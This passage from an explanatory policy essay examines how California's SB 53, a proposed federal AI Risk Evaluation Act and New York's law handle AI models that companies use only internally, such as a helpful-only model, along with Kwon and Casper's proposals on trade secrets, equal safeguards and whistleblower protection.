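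The developer only has to show that internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than AI systems and other tools already available to the public. For a helpful-only model, it must show that the controls on the 200 employees make up for the missing refusals. The test is sensible, but it gets easier to pass as public models become more dangerous, even if the internal model stays the same.

### A federal bill that stops at the company's door

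In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create an evaluation programme for advanced AI, run by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. That would give the federal government far more information than the summaries California receives.

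However, the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a model, or giving access to it, outside the developer's custody. Its main enforcement tool is to ban developers that don't comply from deploying models. The developer in the example never releases its helpful-only model, so the ban wouldn't apply. Kwon and Casper note that a company could break the duty to take part for years without anyone finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

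Kwon and Casper discuss two main objections to laws that reach further inside companies. One is that giving governments access to models and test results could expose trade secrets, through leaks or security breaches. They reply that other industries have managed this risk. Drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing a drug on people, and US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. The comparison is fair as far as secrecy goes, but it is less reassuring about expertise, because a government would need inspectors who understand systems that may change every week.

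The other objection is that broad rules would burden ordinary research. A team that trains dozens of short-lived experimental models can't write a full safety case for each one. Kwon and Casper suggest basing rules on what a system does, for example whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The helpful-only model would meet the second condition, but regulators would depend on the company to report this. A limit based on how much computing power a model uses in operation would be easier to check but less closely tied to danger.

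They also propose something close to equal safeguards, arguing that an internal system should meet the same security and safety requirements as a comparable system that the law already regulates on release. They say this wouldn't create new burdens, because developers already meet these requirements for their public products. That is too optimistic for helpful-only models, which researchers need because they lack a safeguard that public models have. A workable law would probably make the safeguards on public models the default for staff and require a written exemption for anything weaker, naming the users, the reason and the end date.

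Someone would still have to reveal violations of such a law, and Kwon and Casper think employees may be the only reliable source. New York's act doesn't protect whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most of the 200 employees in the example might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
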